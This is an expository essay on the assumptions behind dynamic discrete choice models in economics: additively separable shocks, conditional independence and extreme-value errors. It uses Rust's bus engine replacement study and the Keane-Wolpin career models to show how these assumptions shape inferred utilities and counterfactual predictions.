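# Additive separability and independent extreme-value shocks in dynamic choice models: what they rule out and how they shape inferred utilities

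## The dynamic choice model and its assumptions about unobserved shocks

A dynamic discrete choice model is a statistical model of a person or firm that repeatedly picks one option from a short list, knowing that today's pick changes the situation it will face tomorrow. Economists use such models to infer preferences from a record of situations and choices, by looking for the payoffs under which those choices would have been the best ones available. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) traces the approach to a few papers from the mid-1980s on fertility, occupations, patent renewal and machine replacement. Once researchers have estimated the payoffs, they can change the rules in the model and solve it again to get a counterfactual, which is a prediction of behaviour or welfare under a change that the data do not contain. In one retirement study that Aguirregabiria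 and Mira describe, counterfactuals suggested that Americans retire at 65 in large numbers mostly because of the rules of Social Security and Medicare.

The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust 1987), which studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. The cost of running a bus (repairs, fuel, insurance, and the customer goodwill lost in breakdowns) rises with the miles since the last replacement. A replacement reset that mileage to zero and cost about $8,000 on average for the buses in the estimation sample. Rust had monthly odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, and estimated the model on 104 of them. He wanted to learn how fast running costs, including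 lost goodwill, rise with mileage as Zurcher perceived them, which was not recorded in any ledger.

### Why the model needs shocks

If Zurcher considered only mileage, his best policy would be to replace each engine once it reached a fixed threshold. More generally, the best action in this kind of decision problem is a fixed function of whatever the decision-maker takes into account, so a researcher who observes all of it should see the same action whenever the same state recurs. The bus records show that Zurcher did not decide on mileage alone, since he replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Differences between bus models do not explain this spread. The 37 GMC buses of 1975 all had the same type of engine, yet one engine was replaced at 121,300 miles and another at 387,300, so no single threshold fits both, whatever costs the researcher assumes.

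Rust treated the error in the model as information that Zurcher has and the researcher lacks, so Zurcher's choice is exactly optimal given what he knows and looks random only to the researcher. He rejected the simpler approach of keeping the threshold and adding a random error to the predicted choice. He argued that this is internally inconsistent, because it assumes that Zurcher optimises and also that he departs from the optimum at random. In Rust's version, keeping an engine might be unusually bad in a month when some component fails and the bus has to go into the shop, and unusually good after a driver reports that the bus is running smoothly. Replacement may look worse than usual when all the service bays are full, and better when the shop has spare engines in stock.

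Adding shocks also helps a researcher estimate more parameters. The threshold model reduces replacement behavior to one number, the cut-off mileage, from which a researcher can recover at most one cost parameter. With shocks, the probability of replacement can rise with mileage along many different curves, and the shape of the curve gives information about several parameters.

### The decision problem in symbols

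Write x for the observed state (here, mileage), a for the action (keep or replace), and ε for everything relevant that the decision-maker sees and the researcher does not. A prime marks next period's value. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's utility relative to this period's. Let U be one period's utility in full, and let W be the best total the decision-maker can expect once the current ε is in view. W solves the Bellman equation, the condition that value today equals the best available sum of utility today and discounted expected value tomorrow:

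$$W(x,\varepsilon)=\max_a\{\,U(x,\varepsilon,a)+\beta\,E[W(x',\varepsilon')\mid x,\varepsilon,a]\,\}$$

Rust gave two reasons why the equation is nearly useless for estimation in this form. First, the unobserved part ε is usually continuous and has several dimensions, so even a rough grid over x and ε together is too large to handle. Second, the unknown function W depends on ε, so the researcher must compute W and then average over ε to get the probability of each choice. Both steps must be repeated for every trial value of the cost parameters. Researchers avoid these problems by making four assumptions about ε.

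### The assumptions, stated separately

Additive separability is an assumption about utility within a single period:

$$U(x,\varepsilon,a)=u(x,a)+\varepsilon(a)$$

The flow payoff u(x,a) is the part of the period's utility that depends only on the observed state and the action. For Zurcher, the flow payoff of keeping the engine is minus the running cost at the current mileage, and the flow payoff of replacing it is minus the sum of the price of an engine and the running cost at zero miles. Each action also has a utility shock ε(a), which Zurcher sees but the researcher does not. The shock raises or lowers the utility of an action without changing how mileage affects costs. Aguirregabiria and Mira add that each shock has mean zero and can take any real value. Every action therefore has some chance of being the best one in every state, so no recorded choice can have a likelihood of zero.

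Conditional independence is an assumption about how states and shocks evolve together. It requires their joint transition to factor into two pieces:

$$p(x',\varepsilon'\mid x,\varepsilon,a)=q(\varepsilon'\mid x')\;p(x'\mid x,a)$$

The factor q means that, given next month's mileage, this month's shocks carry no further news about next month's. The other factor means that shocks affect next month's mileage only through the action Zurcher takes. Rust conceded that this is a strong assumption and defended it by what it saves. Under the factorisation, the expected value of the future depends on x and a alone, since nothing in the current ε helps to predict it. The researcher can therefore average the shocks out and work with two smaller objects. One is the ex-ante value V(x), the expected value of being in state x before the current shocks are drawn, which is W(x,ε) averaged over q(ε|x). The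 other is the conditional value

$$v(x,a)=u(x,a)+\beta\sum_{x'}V(x')\,p(x'\mid x,a),$$

the flow payoff of a plus the discounted expected value of behaving optimally afterwards, without the current shock. Rust sorted mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles, so V was a list of 90 numbers. Had he needed a grid of even 20 points for each of the two shocks, the list would have had 36,000.

The factorisation also makes the likelihood of a bus's history a product of choice probabilities and mileage transition probabilities. Rust could therefore estimate the mileage process first, from the odometer readings alone and without solving any decision problem, and then estimate the costs.

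Versions of this assumption differ in strength. Rust (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, the theoretical companion to the bus paper, noted that his results also hold if next period's shocks depend on the previous state and action, as long as they do not depend on the previous shocks. Aguirregabiria and Mira split the factorisation into two assumptions: shocks are independent and identically distributed over time and across people, and the next observed state does not depend on current shocks. Together these imply Rust's condition and are slightly stronger, because they also include the assumption discussed next.

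Independence of the shocks from the state means that q(ε|x) is one and the same distribution F(ε) for every x. The factorisation does not require this. It leaves room for shocks that are, say, more widely spread on old engines than on new ones. With a common F, and with additive separability and conditional independence in place, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(x)=\int \max_a\Big[u(x,a)+\varepsilon(a)+\beta\sum_{x'}V(x')\,p(x'\mid x,a)\Big]\,dF(\varepsilon)$$

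and the choice probability p(a|x), the probability that the decision-maker chooses a in observed state x, is

$$p(a\mid x)=\Pr\nolimits_F\big[\,v(x,a)+\varepsilon(a)\ \ge\ v(x,b)+\varepsilon(b)\ \text{ for every action } b\,\big]$$

The shape of F is unspecified here. With a common F, the researcher can use the same rule at every mileage to turn conditional values into choice probabilities. If Zurcher replaces engines more often at 300,000 miles than at 100,000, the reason under the model must be a difference in v.

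The choice probability p(a|x) is the derivative of V(x) with respect to v(x,a), a result Rust took from the theory of static choice. If v(x,a) rises by a small amount while the other conditional values stay fixed, the integral for V(x) rises by that amount times p(a|x), because the increase matters only when the decision-maker picks a. A researcher who has a formula for this expected maximum can therefore differentiate it to get the choice probabilities, but for most distributions F no such formula exists.

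The last assumption supplies one. It is that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (the type-I extreme-value distribution, a single-peaked curve with a longer tail on the right), independently across actions and with one common scale σ. The probability that a shock falls below e is then

$$\Pr[\varepsilon(a)\le e]=\exp\{-\exp[-(e/\sigma+\gamma)]\},$$

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, included so that the mean is zero. The shock scale σ measures the spread of the shocks, and researchers usually set it to 1. Both integrals now have exact solutions. The choice probabilities take the logit form

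$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp[v(x,a)/\sigma]}{\sum_b \exp[v(x,b)/\sigma]}$$

and the ex-ante value is a "log-sum":

$$V(x)=\sigma\log\sum_b \exp[v(x,b)/\sigma]$$

If σ is 1 and keeping the engine beats replacing it by 4 units of conditional value at some mileage, the logit formula gives a replacement probability of about 1.8 per cent in that month. The probability rises to about 12 per cent if the gap is 2, and to one half if it is zero. The log-sum is always larger than the best single conditional value, because the decision-maker will see the shocks before choosing and can switch when they make the other action better. This flexibility adds only 0.02 when the gap is 4, and 0.69 when there is no gap. The logit formula can also be used to calculate the gap from a replacement probability. In Rust's estimates for the 1975 buses, the monthly replacement probability levels off at about 7 per cent at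 very high mileage, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.6 in favour of keeping the engine.

Economists often call the model that combines all these assumptions the dynamic logit. When actions do not affect later states, the future term in v(x,a) is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the choice probabilities and leaves the static logit model of one-off choices.

### Why researchers adopted them

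These assumptions were made to save computing time, as the early papers acknowledge. Rust's estimation method has an inner loop, which solves the Bellman equation for one trial set of parameters, and an outer loop, which searches for the parameters that fit best. For a general F, the inner loop has to evaluate an integral with as many dimensions as there are actions, at every state and every step. Even with the closed forms, one pass through the inner loop took about a minute on his IBM PC, and one evaluation of the likelihood on the full data of about 16,000 bus-months took about four minutes.

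Rust considered normal shocks, the natural alternative, in 1985 but set them aside because they require numerical integration. The maximum of several independent Gumbel variables with equal scale is also Gumbel, but the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. He suggested extreme-value distributions to save computer time, and thought that more general distributions might become usable if computing became cheap enough.

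Computing became cheap, but researchers kept using the dynamic logit. Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that it is still by far the most common choice in applied work. They credit its closed forms to the bus paper and to a later handbook chapter, Rust (1994), *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*. Researchers choose this F for convenience, without evidence about the actual shocks, such as how service bays fill up in Madison. The choice can matter for the results. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, list a wrong shock distribution among the important problems of discrete choice models because it affects the counterfactuals.

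### Dropping one assumption at a time

These assumptions are usually made together, but a researcher can drop one and keep the others. Norets and Shimizu drop only the Gumbel shape. They keep additive shocks that are independent over time and independent of the state, so the general equations for V(x) and p(a|x) above still hold. For F they use a mixture of Gumbel distributions with different centres and spreads, which can approximate a wide class of smooth distributions and still gives closed forms, though longer ones.

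The assumption that the shocks are independent of the state can also be dropped on its own. If the shocks are Gumbel but more spread out at high mileage, the scale σ becomes a function σ(x), and the logit and log-sum formulas hold with σ(x) in place of σ.

Dropping conditional independence causes much bigger problems. Suppose the shocks are additive and Gumbel in every month, but a good month for an engine tends to be followed by another. Zurcher's expectations about the future now depend on the current shock, so the value he assigns to each action is no longer a fixed number v(x,a) plus a Gumbel variable, and the logit formula fails.

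A model can drop additive separability and still keep most of the dynamic structure. Aguirregabiria and Mira give the example of Keane and Wolpin's model of young men who choose each year between school, home and three kinds of work. Shocks to skill multiply the wage, so they do not enter utility as a separate term. Also unlike the dynamic logit, the model has normal shocks that are correlated across occupations, and each man has lasting talents that the researcher cannot see. For men with the same talents, the yearly shocks are still independent over time, and an ex-ante value that depends only on the observed state still solves a Bellman equation with the full utility U inside the integral. Keane and Wolpin had to approximate those integrals by simulation.

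## Additive separability of payoffs and shocks

When utility has the form u(x,a) + ε(a) and the shocks have the same distribution F in every state, an unfavorable shock at a given percentile of F lowers utility by the same amount in every state. This is plausible for some of Zurcher's shocks, such as a full service bay, which makes replacement about equally inconvenient at any mileage. It is less plausible for a failed component, which may cause far more trouble on a worn engine than on a fresh one. The model cannot represent a shock whose effect grows with mileage.

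### What the assumption excludes

Suppose Zurcher cares more about running costs in some months than in others, perhaps because the city council has been complaining about breakdowns. The utility of keeping an engine is then −(c + η)x, where x is mileage, c is the usual cost per mile and η is this month's deviation from it. The unobserved part is −ηx, which for the same η is thirty times as large at 300,000 miles as at 10,000. Economists call c + η a random coefficient. It violates the assumption that shocks are additive and drawn from a common F whenever the attribute it multiplies, here mileage, varies across states.

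Aguirregabiria and Mira discuss a higher-stakes case, the decision to retire. In their example, the flow payoff contains a function of consumption multiplied by a term that depends on health, marital status and age. The value of an extra dollar can therefore vary only with what the researcher observes. The model cannot attribute an early retirement to an unobserved tendency to care little about income. Nor can someone in the model be unsure how much she will value money in ten years, except through changes in health, marital status and age. Aguirregabiria and Mira think that this may distort estimates of risk aversion, but that the assumption may do little harm if the data are rich enough in observed variables. That defence is fair where surveys record what matters, as they often do with health, but not where they omit a relevant factor, such as a dependent relative.

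The model also rules out noise that grows with the stakes. In the dynamic logit with σ = 1, a person picks an option that is 2 units worse than its only rival about 12 per cent of the time. If every payoff were ten times as large, the gap would be 20 and the probability about two in a billion. People who judge large sums less precisely than small ones would pick the worse option far more often than that. If the spread of the shocks is simply proportional to payoffs, the only problem is that the units of utility change from state to state. But a random coefficient can also change how the shocks to different actions are correlated, which rescaling utility cannot correct.

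### The same wage shock at two wages

Two people each decide whether to work this year or stay at home. One usually earns 10 and the other usually earns 100. Utility is measured in money. Each year's wage offer is 20 per cent above or below the usual wage, with equal chances, so the shock adds or subtracts 2 for the low-paid worker and 20 for the high-paid one. A year at home is worth 5 less than the usual wage to each of them, which is 5 for the low-paid worker and 95 for the high-paid one.

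The low-paid worker is offered 8 or 12 and always works, while the high-paid worker is offered 80 or 120 and works only when the offer is 120. Working is better by 5 on average for both, and under additive separability with a common F, nothing else affects the probability of working in a one-off choice. The two would therefore have to work with the same probability. A shock of plus or minus 2 would make both work every year, and a shock of plus or minus 20 would make both work half the time. No other single distribution can fit both workers either.

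A researcher who does not know what a year at home is worth can still fit both records by inferring the wrong value. If she assumes shocks of plus or minus 2, she concludes that the high-paid worker, who works half the time, is nearly indifferent, with working better than staying at home by less than 2, or even worse than staying at home. If she assumes shocks of plus or minus 20, she concludes that working is better by at least 20 for the low-paid worker, who never stays at home. Working is actually better by 5 for both workers. The fit does not reveal the mistake, because the inferred utilities absorb all of it.

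Whether a wage shock is additive depends on the curvature of the utility function. If utility is the logarithm of consumption and both workers live on their wages alone, a 20 per cent shock adds 0.18 or subtracts 0.22 at either wage, and additivity holds exactly. If the low-paid worker instead has a spouse who earns 90, her consumption is 98 or 102, and the same wage shock moves her utility by only about 0.02. The high-paid worker living alone also consumes 100 on average, but with swings ten times as large.

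Keane, Todd and Wolpin (2011), in *The Structural Estimation of Behavioral Models*, show how much a labour economist has to assume to keep the shocks additive. Their introductory model is of a married woman's decision to work. Utility is linear in consumption, and the wage is a linear function of her characteristics plus a normal shock, which allows negative wage offers. They chose this wage equation, which they admit is unconventional, to get a decision rule with an additive error. Under these assumptions, the husband's income does not affect her decision. Keane and colleagues call the additive structure "fragile" because it disappears if the shock enters the logarithm of the wage or if utility is nonlinear in consumption. Labour economists usually use the logarithmic wage equation, for reasons of both theory and fit, so the evidence in this field goes against the additive version.

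### Any utility can be rewritten in additive form

The list of exclusions above depends on the common F, and discussions of additive separability often miss this. Let U(x,a,η) be any one-period utility, where η stands for everything the researcher does not see and may enter in any way at all. Assume only that U has a finite mean in each state. Define the flow payoff as that mean and the shock as the deviation from it:

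$$u(x,a)=E[\,U(x,a,\eta)\mid x\,],\qquad \varepsilon(a)=U(x,a,\eta)-u(x,a)$$

$$\Rightarrow\quad U(x,a,\eta)=u(x,a)+\varepsilon(a),\qquad E[\,\varepsilon(a)\mid x\,]=0$$

Utility is now additive, and the person's choices don't change because the utilities are the same numbers. In the wage example, u is the usual wage w, and ε is plus or minus 0.2w. For Zurcher's random coefficient, with η averaging zero, u is −cx and ε is −ηx. Additivity therefore excludes nothing unless we also hold the distribution of ε fixed across states.

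The rewriting also works in a dynamic model. If next period's η depends only on next period's observed state, so does next period's ε, and conditional independence still holds. Rust's version of that assumption lets the shocks depend on mileage, so his general theorem covers random coefficients and percentage wage shocks. His formulas for the bus data don't cover them, because they use the same Gumbel density at every mileage.

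Aguirregabiria and Mira's definition requires that a shock can take any real value, but a rewritten shock may not. A wage cannot fall below zero, so its deviation has a lower bound. Some choices may then have probability zero, such as a year at home for the low-paid worker above, which complicates estimation.

### Why the rewriting does not rescue counterfactuals

An additive model with a separate shock distribution estimated for every state can describe existing behaviour correctly. It can still give wrong predictions, because a policy that changes payoffs may also change the shock distributions.

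Suppose a worker has a usual wage of 100, faces the same 20 per cent shock, and values a year at home at 35. Her wage offer is either 80 or 120, so she always works. The government is considering either a flat fee of 50 on anyone who works or a 50 per cent tax on wages. Both lower her average payoff from working to 50. With the fee she takes home 30 or 70, and works half the time. With the tax she takes home 40 or 60, and still always works. A researcher who has estimated u = 100 and a deviation of plus or minus 20 will subtract 50 from u in both cases and predict that she works half the time, which is right for the fee but wrong for the tax. To tell the two policies apart, the researcher has to know that the shock is a percentage of the wage, and rewriting the payoff as u plus a deviation discards that information.

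Such exercises assume, as Keane and colleagues state explicitly, that changing an observed variable in a counterfactual leaves the joint distribution of the unobserved ones unchanged. This is reasonable for the percentage shock η, since there is no reason to expect a tax to make wage offers more or less variable in percentage terms. But it is false for the deviation ε, because the tax halves ε.

Data on other workers can sometimes fill the gap. If others earn 50 untaxed, with a deviation of plus or minus 10, their behaviour shows what the tax would do, provided that both groups value a year at home equally. Keane and colleagues make a similar point about a child-care subsidy. If the data recorded every wage offer, including those women turned down, a researcher could predict the subsidy's effect by comparing women offered one wage with women offered a wage higher by the equivalent of the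 subsidy. This works only for policies that put people in a position that others in the data already occupy.

### Career-choice models with shocks inside the wage

The best-known models without additive shocks are those of Keane and Wolpin (1994), in *The Solution and Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models*, and their 1997 study of young men's careers. Britton and Waltmann (2021), in *Revisiting the solution of dynamic discrete choice models*, set out the earlier model in full. In each of 40 periods a person chooses between blue-collar work, white-collar work, school and home. The utility of working in an occupation is the wage there:

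$$\text{wage}=\exp(\alpha_0+\alpha_1 s+\alpha_2 k-\alpha_3 k^2+\alpha_4 m-\alpha_5 m^2+\eta)$$

Here s is years of schooling, k is experience in that occupation, m is experience in the other one, and the α's are parameters to estimate. The shock η is normally distributed, and the person sees it before choosing. School and home have additive shocks, and all four shocks may be correlated. Since η is inside the exponential, it multiplies the wage by e^η. If η has a standard deviation of 0.2, the wage has a standard deviation of about 20 per cent of its mean at every level of schooling. This is a smooth version of the two-worker example.

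In a dynamic model, whether shocks are proportional or additive also affects the value of future choices. Take two occupations with the same usual wage and independent shocks of 20 per cent either way. The better offer is high three times in four, so it averages 1.1 times the usual wage. Being able to choose between the occupations therefore adds 1 for someone who usually earns 10, and 10 for someone who usually earns 100. With additive shocks from a common F, it would add the same amount for both. Schooling that raises wages in both occupations therefore has an extra return in the Keane–Wolpin model, and a researcher who fitted a model with additive shocks to the same careers might mistake that return for a liking for school.

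The wage shock also affects which wages appear in the data. The high-paid worker in the earlier example works only when the offer is 120, so her recorded wages are all 120, although her offers average 100. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out that this selection biases an ordinary regression on observed wages. The researcher has to estimate the wage parameters together with the rest of the utility function, solving the full decision problem at each trial value.

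A model can keep both logarithmic wages and additive shocks if it assumes that people choose before they learn the wage shock. The retirement model does this. The researcher averages the flow payoff over the wage shock and adds a separate Gumbel shock to the utility of each action. Keane and colleagues describe the same approach and note that observed wages are then free of selection. But the assumption is hard to believe for anyone who turns down a job because the pay is too low.

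The Keane–Wolpin approach is computationally demanding because it simulates the ex-ante value V(x). At each state the researcher draws many sets of shocks, finds the best option for each draw, and averages the resulting values. Britton and Waltmann count 163,409 such expectations in one solution of the 1994 model. A modern computer computes them in seconds, but estimation typically requires solving the model many thousands of times. Not all of this computation results from giving up additivity. Additive normal shocks would also need numerical integration, and Aguirregabiria and Mira regard the correlation between shocks as the more important obstacle to closed forms in the 1997 model.

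Keane and Wolpin reduce the computation by simulating the expectation at only a random subset of states. At those states they subtract the highest of the options' average values from the expectation, which is never smaller. They regress this excess on how far each option's average lies below the best, then use the fitted regression to predict the excess at all the other states. Researchers used the method widely in the late 1990s and the 2000s but have rarely used it since, because it proved unreliable in some settings. Britton and Waltmann trace one failure to models in which people differ a great deal from the start. One option then has the highest average value at nearly every state, so there is too little variation to estimate the regression well. They propose drawing the shocks more evenly, simulating the states that people in the data reach, and skipping the regression when it is unstable.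 In tests on simulated data, the improved method was about ten times faster than a full solution with the same number of draws, and nearly as accurate.

Giving up additivity also limits which estimation methods can be used. Britton and Waltmann note that methods for inferring payoffs from observed choice probabilities without repeatedly solving the decision problem generally require additive errors.

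### Choosing how much as well as which

The conflict with additivity is greatest when people choose an amount as well as an option, such as how much to consume and whether to work. A person with an unusually strong taste for consumption this year will spend more and be more willing to work. The same shock affects both choices by raising the marginal utility of consumption.

Bruneel-Zupanc (2025), in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, reviews the usual ways around this. Some researchers divide consumption into brackets and treat each bracket as a discrete option with its own additive shock. He objects that choosing a distribution for those shocks amounts to assuming how people with different tastes sort themselves into work. Others assume that people decide whether to work before they learn their taste for consumption, the same kind of timing assumption as in the retirement model.

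His own method lets the taste shock enter both decisions. To separate the effect of working on consumption from the effect of taste on both, he uses whether the person worked last year. If changing status is costly, having worked last year makes work more likely this year. The method assumes that last year's work has no direct effect on this year's consumption, once the researcher accounts for this year's work status, the person's other observed circumstances and any lasting differences in taste. This assumption is the weak point, and it would fail if, for instance, working created lasting spending habits. The method also requires consumption to rise with the taste shock. After estimating the consumption and work decisions from the data, he recovers preferences from the conditions that optimal choices must satisfy, without solving the model. Even in a simple test model, this was hundreds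 of times faster than the best available alternative.

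## Conditional independence over time

A researcher can rewrite any utility shock as an additive one, but the rewriting leaves open how long the shock lasts and what else it affects. Conditional independence is an assumption about both. By the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities, every joint transition of states and shocks has the form

$$p(x',\varepsilon'\mid x,\varepsilon,a)=p(\varepsilon'\mid x',x,\varepsilon,a)\;p(x'\mid x,\varepsilon,a)$$

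Under conditional independence, given the next observed state x′, the next shock ε′ does not depend on the current observed state x, shock ε or action a. Given x and a, x′ does not depend on ε. Rust presented these as two separate restrictions, and either can fail while the other holds.

### Shocks without memory or side effects

Because the first factor omits x, ε and a, a shock depends on the past only through mileage in the same period. Shocks can still be correlated over time. If bad months are more common at high mileage, for example, they will cluster on old engines without violating the assumption.

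Conditional independence fails if a mechanic has told Zurcher about a hairline crack that does not show in the mileage but will add to running costs every month until he replaces the engine. The shock to keeping this engine is bad this month and will be bad again next month, whatever the mileage. Zurcher also reacts more strongly to the crack than to a one-time expense equal to its monthly cost, because he expects to pay for it again. The cause need not be mechanical, since a superintendent who always overrated certain engines would leave the same pattern in the records.

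Removing ε from the second factor means that shocks affect mileage only through Zurcher's action. An unobserved driving pattern can violate this restriction even if it is independent from month to month. Suppose each bus gets a random route every month, with equal chances of a long one that adds 6,000 miles and a short one that adds 2,000. Long routes are hard on engines, so Zurcher keeps every engine that is due for a short route but only half of those due for a long one. The engines he keeps then travel about 3,300 miles a month on average, although the average would be 4,000 if he kept them all. A researcher who estimates the mileage transition for "keep" from these records will underestimate how much mileage keeping an engine adds.

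Researchers usually accept this restriction for convenience. *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2023), for example, justifies it on the grounds that it makes the effects of observed and unobserved changes much easier to tell apart.

The Madison records give some grounds for doubting conditional independence. Rust noted that the company moved its older buses to charter work and low-mileage routes, and that lighter use is an obvious substitute for more maintenance. If Zurcher also spared individual buses with poor engines, the engine's unobserved condition affected mileage even without a replacement. Monthly mileage was also persistent. Comparing each bus with its own average, Rust found that an extra 100 miles in one month went with about 42 extra miles the next. Mileage therefore depended on something missing from the state, perhaps the route. The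 relation was no longer significant at the 1 per cent level once he had sorted the data into bins, and he kept the simpler model. Persistent routes would not violate the no-side-effects restriction if they had no influence on Zurcher's decisions, but that seems unlikely if they wear out engines.

### Selection that looks like a fall in costs

Shocks that are correlated over time can mislead a researcher even when no engine's condition changes. Suppose 1,000 new engines look identical in the records, but half are reliable and half are troublesome, and only Zurcher knows which are which. In any period, he replaces each reliable engine with probability 0.1 and each troublesome one with probability 0.5. The table includes each original engine until he replaces it.

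| Period | Reliable engines still in use | Troublesome engines still in use | Replacement rate | Inferred advantage of keeping (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 450 | 250 | 0.243 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 405 | 125 | 0.194 | 1.42 |

The pooled rate falls because the troublesome engines leave faster. They make up half of the engines at the start and less than a quarter two periods later.

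An analyst who assumes conditional independence treats all engines of the same age as identical except for this period's shock. She uses the logit formula to convert each replacement rate into a gap in conditional value between keeping and replacing, shown in the last column. The gap grows with age, so she concludes that old engines are cheaper to keep than new ones. The true gap is 2.20 for a reliable engine and zero for a troublesome one, at every age.

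The analyst's model fits the pooled rates perfectly, but its counterfactuals are wrong. Suppose the company freezes all replacements for the first two periods without warning, then lifts the freeze. The analyst expects Zurcher to replace 19 per cent of the engines in period 3, because that is his usual rate for engines of that age. He replaces 30 per cent, because no troublesome engines were replaced during the freeze.

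Real engines wear out, so selection is more likely to hide part of a rise in costs than to create an apparent fall. Rust's estimated replacement curve for the 1975 buses, which levels off at about 7 per cent a month, could partly reflect this selection. Rust's explanation was that repairs gradually renew an old engine, component by component. Zurcher agreed that his replacement rate levelled off and said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. This supports Rust's explanation, but the only engines Zurcher saw at 350,000 miles were those good enough to get that far.

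*Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating Dynamic Microeconomic Models* (Blevins, 2011) develops estimators for persistent shocks, and the published version describes the result of ignoring such shocks as "a dynamic form of sample selection bias". The problem is just as serious in research on competition between firms, where Aguirregabiria and colleagues consider separating true from spurious dynamics a key issue. A shop that was open last year is likely to be open this year, either because opening a shop is expensive or because this one has a good location. An analyst who rules out lasting unobserved differences will attribute all the persistence to the cost of opening.

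### Rust's test of the assumption

Rust tested whether shocks depend on earlier shocks by adding last month's decision to the model as a predictor of this month's decision. Once the model accounts for mileage, last month's decision should help predict this month's only if shocks are dependent over time. Last month's decision carries information about last month's shock, which would then carry information about this month's shock.

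Rust found no strong evidence against conditional independence for the 37 buses from 1975 (p = 0.15), but he rejected it for the newer buses (p = 0.004) and for both sets together (p = 0.000004). He suspected that lasting differences between buses were the cause and suggested dividing them into more homogeneous groups. His explanation is plausible, since the newer set combined buses from three manufacturers.

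The test also depends on the rest of the model being right. These results use a discount factor of 0.9999. When Rust set it to zero, so that Zurcher ignored the future in the model, the test rejected the assumption for every set of buses, including the 1975 buses.

Even the favourable result is weak evidence about hidden defects. For any engine more than a month old, last month's decision must have been to keep it, so the added variable cannot distinguish an old engine that has survived because it is good from one that has only just gone bad. The records contain little else that could reveal lasting differences. Five of the 1975 buses never had an engine replaced, and the other 32 had 33 replacements between them, so only one bus had two.

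### Permanent unobserved types

If the differences between engines last, a researcher can add them to the model as unobserved types. Each engine belongs to some type k, a share π_k of engines are of that type, and conditional independence holds within each type. The likelihood of one engine's history is then

$$L=\sum_k \pi_k \prod_t p_k(a_t\mid x_t)\,p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$$

Because the sum over types is outside the product over months, past choices about an engine help predict the next one. A model with two types and the analyst's model with falling costs both reproduce the replacement rates in the table above exactly. If she observes only the age at which each engine is replaced, she cannot tell which model is right, however much data she has.

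The researcher needs something that affects the types differently. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, work out how much variation is enough. In their simplest case, three periods are enough if the observed variables take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough. A jump in the price of engines might provide this variation if Zurcher postponed replacing troublesome engines but hardly changed his treatment of reliable ones. When past choices also affect current ones, their result requires at least six periods and decision rules that stay the same over time.

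*Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) made such models practical to estimate. The method alternates between two steps. First, given a guess at the parameters, the researcher calculates the probability that each engine is of each type. In the example, an engine that has survived two periods is reliable with probability 0.76. Second, she re-estimates the parameters, counting that engine as 0.76 of a reliable engine and 0.24 of a troublesome one. She repeats both steps until the estimates settle. She has to choose the number of types herself.

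Other approaches avoid a short list of types but impose other restrictions. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) allows the lasting difference to vary continuously and to be related in any way to the state in which a person or engine first appears in the data. Allowing for this relationship matters because selection often begins before the records do. For example, a bus that enters the data at 200,000 miles is probably one of the better ones. But the lasting difference must not affect how the observed state changes, so a bad engine must gain miles just as a good one does.

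*Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) places no restriction on how the lasting differences are distributed and allows people to have different discount factors. The method still assumes Gumbel shocks, and it requires the lasting difference to enter the flow payoff separately from any state that past choices have shaped. In the bus example, a bad engine could cost an extra $50 every month, but its costs could not rise faster with mileage than a good engine's. The observed states that respond to choices must also change in a fully predictable way, which monthly mileage does not.

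### Unobserved conditions that change

A permanent unobserved type cannot represent a crack that appears at 150,000 miles. Hu and Shum (2012), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, allow the unobserved state to change over time and do not assume a formula for how it changes. Next period's unobserved state may depend on this period's, but not on anything further back. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices* follows their approach and uses observations from four consecutive periods.

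*Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* points out that the approach also needs the observed state to change differently depending on the unobserved one. That paper's own method requires the opposite, so a researcher has to know whether bad engines accumulate miles differently before choosing between the two. When all the variables are discrete, *A Simple Estimator for Dynamic Models with Serially Correlated Unobservables* offers a version of the approach that needs only elementary matrix calculations, and applies it to doctors' prescriptions.

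Many researchers instead assume a specific form of persistence. Norets (2009), in *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables*, argues that ability, health and tastes are likely to persist, and that engine-specific maintenance costs probably do too. In his version of the bus model, the shock to keeping an engine is ρ times last month's shock plus fresh normal noise, and it returns to zero when Zurcher installs a new engine. The shock to replacing is independent from month to month, as is the shock to keeping when ρ is zero.

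The likelihood now has to average over every possible path of the unseen shock, which for Rust's data can mean an integral with more than 200 dimensions. Norets avoids calculating this integral by treating the monthly shocks as further unknowns. His procedure draws shocks and parameters in turn, each given the current values of the others, until the draws represent all the values consistent with the data. The method requires a known discount factor and at least one shock that does not affect the future. It is also slow, as Norets reports about 50 seconds for 100 draws on a 2002 PC. At that rate, one of his runs of a million draws would take almost six days.

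*Divide and Conquer* (Reich 2018) splits the integral into a long series of small ones, which the researcher can solve one after another. This works when each month's shock depends on the past only through the previous month's shock. Blevins's method instead tracks a large set of guesses about the current shock over time, giving more weight to guesses that explain the observed choices well. Both methods still need a formula for how the shock evolves.

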